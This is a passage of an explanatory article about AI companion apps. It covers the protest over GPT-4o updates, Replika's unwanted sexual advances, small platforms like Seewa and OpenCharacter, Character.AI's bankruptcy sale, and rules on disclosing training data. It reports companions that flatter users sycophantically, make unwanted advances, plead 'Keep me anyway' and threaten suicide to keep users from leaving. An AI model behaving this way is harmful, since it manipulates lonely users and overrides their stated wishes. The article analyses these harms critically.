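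The decisive trigger for the protest over GPT-4o was that users could no longer choose between models, according to a study described in The Decoder's *new research suggests ai model updates are now significant social events*. About 27% of posts from the protest showed signs of a relationship with the model, so attachment alone doesn't explain the protest.

De Freitas recommends that companies minimise updates that change a model's warmth. That would make companions more predictable, but it conflicts with correcting a sycophantic model, because owners may be attached to the behaviour the developer needs to reduce. Letting people keep the old model for a while would reduce the shock, but it would also leave them exposed to the sycophancy for longer.

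### Advances that owners did not ask for

Some owners complain about behaviour they never wanted. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) searched 35,105 negative reviews of Replika on the Google Play store and found 800 that described unwanted sexual advances. Many of the reviewers had wanted a friend or emotional support.

Those 800 are 2.3% of the negative reviews, which is not the rate among users, because the sample leaves out people who were happy with the app and people who left without writing a review. Reviews also rarely show the settings or the messages before the advance, so some companions may have been continuing a romantic conversation.

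Other products have prompted similar complaints. *Technically Love* (2026) analysed Reddit posts about romance with AI and found that 665 (20.2%) described risky or undesired behaviour, including unstable conversation and uncontrolled emotional or sexual expression. International Business Times UK's *AI Breakups Are Leaving People Totally Shattered* describes a man whose companion said "Keep me anyway" when he tried to leave. It also cites a preprint about 16 young adults, one of whom had a companion that threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship.

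A companion might make advances to someone who wants a friend for several reasons connected with data:

- Its training text contains a lot of romance, in which friendly conversations often become romantic.
- Other users reward flirting, and the developer trains a shared model on their ratings.
- Its instructions encourage flirting. Some reviewers suspected that Replika did this to sell paid accounts.
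- Its context contains an earlier romantic message or a memory that the owner has forgotten.

All four explanations for Replika's unwanted advances are plausible but unproven. The experiments on flattery and on simulated users' ratings support parts of them, but nobody has publicly traced an unwanted advance to a particular dataset, rating or instruction.

If Luka had kept the context and the model version, it could test the effect of the instructions by generating a reply again without them. An owner can set the relationship to friendship, delete romantic memories and start a new chat. If the companion still makes romantic advances, the cause is probably outside the text she controls, but she can't tell whether it is the model's weights or a hidden instruction.

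### Companions built on other people's models

A developer may know little more about the model than the owner does. *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, June 2026) draws on interviews with four people who had built companion platforms. Noé Campo built Seewa AI alone in three weeks. At the time of his interview, it had nearly 400 users and about $100 in monthly subscriptions. Minh Luong said that OpenCharacter, which he also ran alone until he sold it to an undisclosed buyer, has 100,000 users.

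Both men could read their users' conversations. Seewa falsely told its users that everything was encrypted. Campo had also built a system that emails users who have been silent for several days. One sample message reads, "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" A user who complained to her companion about her boss would probably not expect to find the complaint in an email, and might not know where to delete it.

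Small developers can choose a model, write its instructions and read what it says to users. How much they can learn about its training depends on how they get it. A developer who rents access to a commercial model normally receives neither the weights nor the training text. One who downloads an open model gets the weights and usually a general description of the training. Few companies publish the training sets, though Ai2 did for Tülu 3. Other people may also have modified an open model since its release.

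Luong let users bring their own models to OpenCharacter, including open models without safety guardrails, which he said would "pretty much say anything". He could see in the chat logs if users' companions behaved badly, but he would have had little means of tracing the behaviour to its source.

If an owner stores an open model on her own computer, only she can replace its weights, so a company can't change her companion on a date of its choosing, as it can with an app. She still can't work out from the weights how the companion will behave, and she loses any safety checks a company would have added.

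### When the developer is sold

Character.AI's owners have recently had to consider a larger change than an update: the sale of the platform. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, saying it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for its platform, apps and AI models. The bid was worth more than $32 million, including non-cash items. The sale needed a judge's approval, and the court scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

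The sale contract covers almost everything that shapes a character's replies. It lists chats, characters made by users, training sets and the models' parameters, including the weights, according to Exame's *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats* (2026). If the buyer keeps using all of them, a companion could behave the same the day after the sale. The buyer could also replace the model later, and owners would have no say.

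Character.AI says that it is selling a platform, not data, and that it will not transfer the accounts or data of anyone under 18. According to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026), a coalition of states objects that the contract doesn't oblige the buyer to respect existing privacy policies or deletion requests once the sale closes. Exame reports that the contract excludes data that Character.AI was legally required to delete before then. A valid deletion request therefore seems to protect an owner better if made before the sale closes.

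She might have had trouble foreseeing any of this from the company's policy. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the policy allows Character.AI to disclose chat transcripts in connection with a sale of the company. According to International Business Times UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*, the same policy stated that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration".

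Owners can export their data, but Tom's Guide's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy* warns that a copy may not preserve a character's behaviour. An export can contain the character's description and old conversations, but not the model's weights.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that no platform had designed an ending for companions, although updates, safety measures and closures all end relationships. Advance notice would at least let an owner save her text and say goodbye.

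### Rules on training data

California, the European Union, China and Italy have each addressed part of this with rules on what developers must publish or how they may use private chats.

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover the sources, the kinds of data and the rough number of data points, and state whether the data include personal information and whether the developer used synthetic data. Retraining and fine-tuning can create a duty to publish a new summary, so the law can apply to a companion company that adapts an existing model. It is less clear what a developer must disclose if it only writes instructions for a model whose training data it has never seen.

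The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. On the official template, providers state whether they trained on users' interactions with their models or other services. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning a companion would rarely use that much, so the summary will usually cover the underlying model and leave out the conversations that shaped the companion's manner.

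China has addressed consent more directly. Its rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The December 2025 draft barred providers from training on users' interactions or sensitive personal information without separate consent, unless the law allowed it. Separate consent means agreeing to that particular use rather than to a whole privacy policy. The protection owners get depends on how closely the final text follows the draft.

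Italy's Garante fined Luka €5 million in 2025, partly because Replika's privacy policy had not properly explained how the company used people's data. The decision doesn't forbid all training on private chats. The authority opened a separate investigation into how Luka handled personal data when it developed and trained the model behind Replika.

An owner would learn little about her companion's behaviour from even a complete summary of this kind. She might learn that a developer trained on private chats, which could affect what she decides to type, but not whether the companion will flatter her or how it will respond if she wants to leave. Machine-learning researchers who read whole datasets were poor at predicting the side effects of training on them, and an owner would have only a description of the data.

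Of the companion companies' disclosures, Replika's warning about votes is probably the most useful to an owner, because it links a kind of data to a behaviour she can watch for. Replika's count of its training dialogues and Chai's mention of user feedback are much less informative. Character.AI's statement that it would use more outside models suggests that a character's behaviour may change, but not when or how.

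Test results would help an owner more than summaries of training data. A developer could publish how often a companion agrees with false beliefs or makes advances after being told to stop, using the same test before and after every update. It could also announce the date of each update and say whether the old version will remain available. The Californian and European summaries don't have to include any of this.
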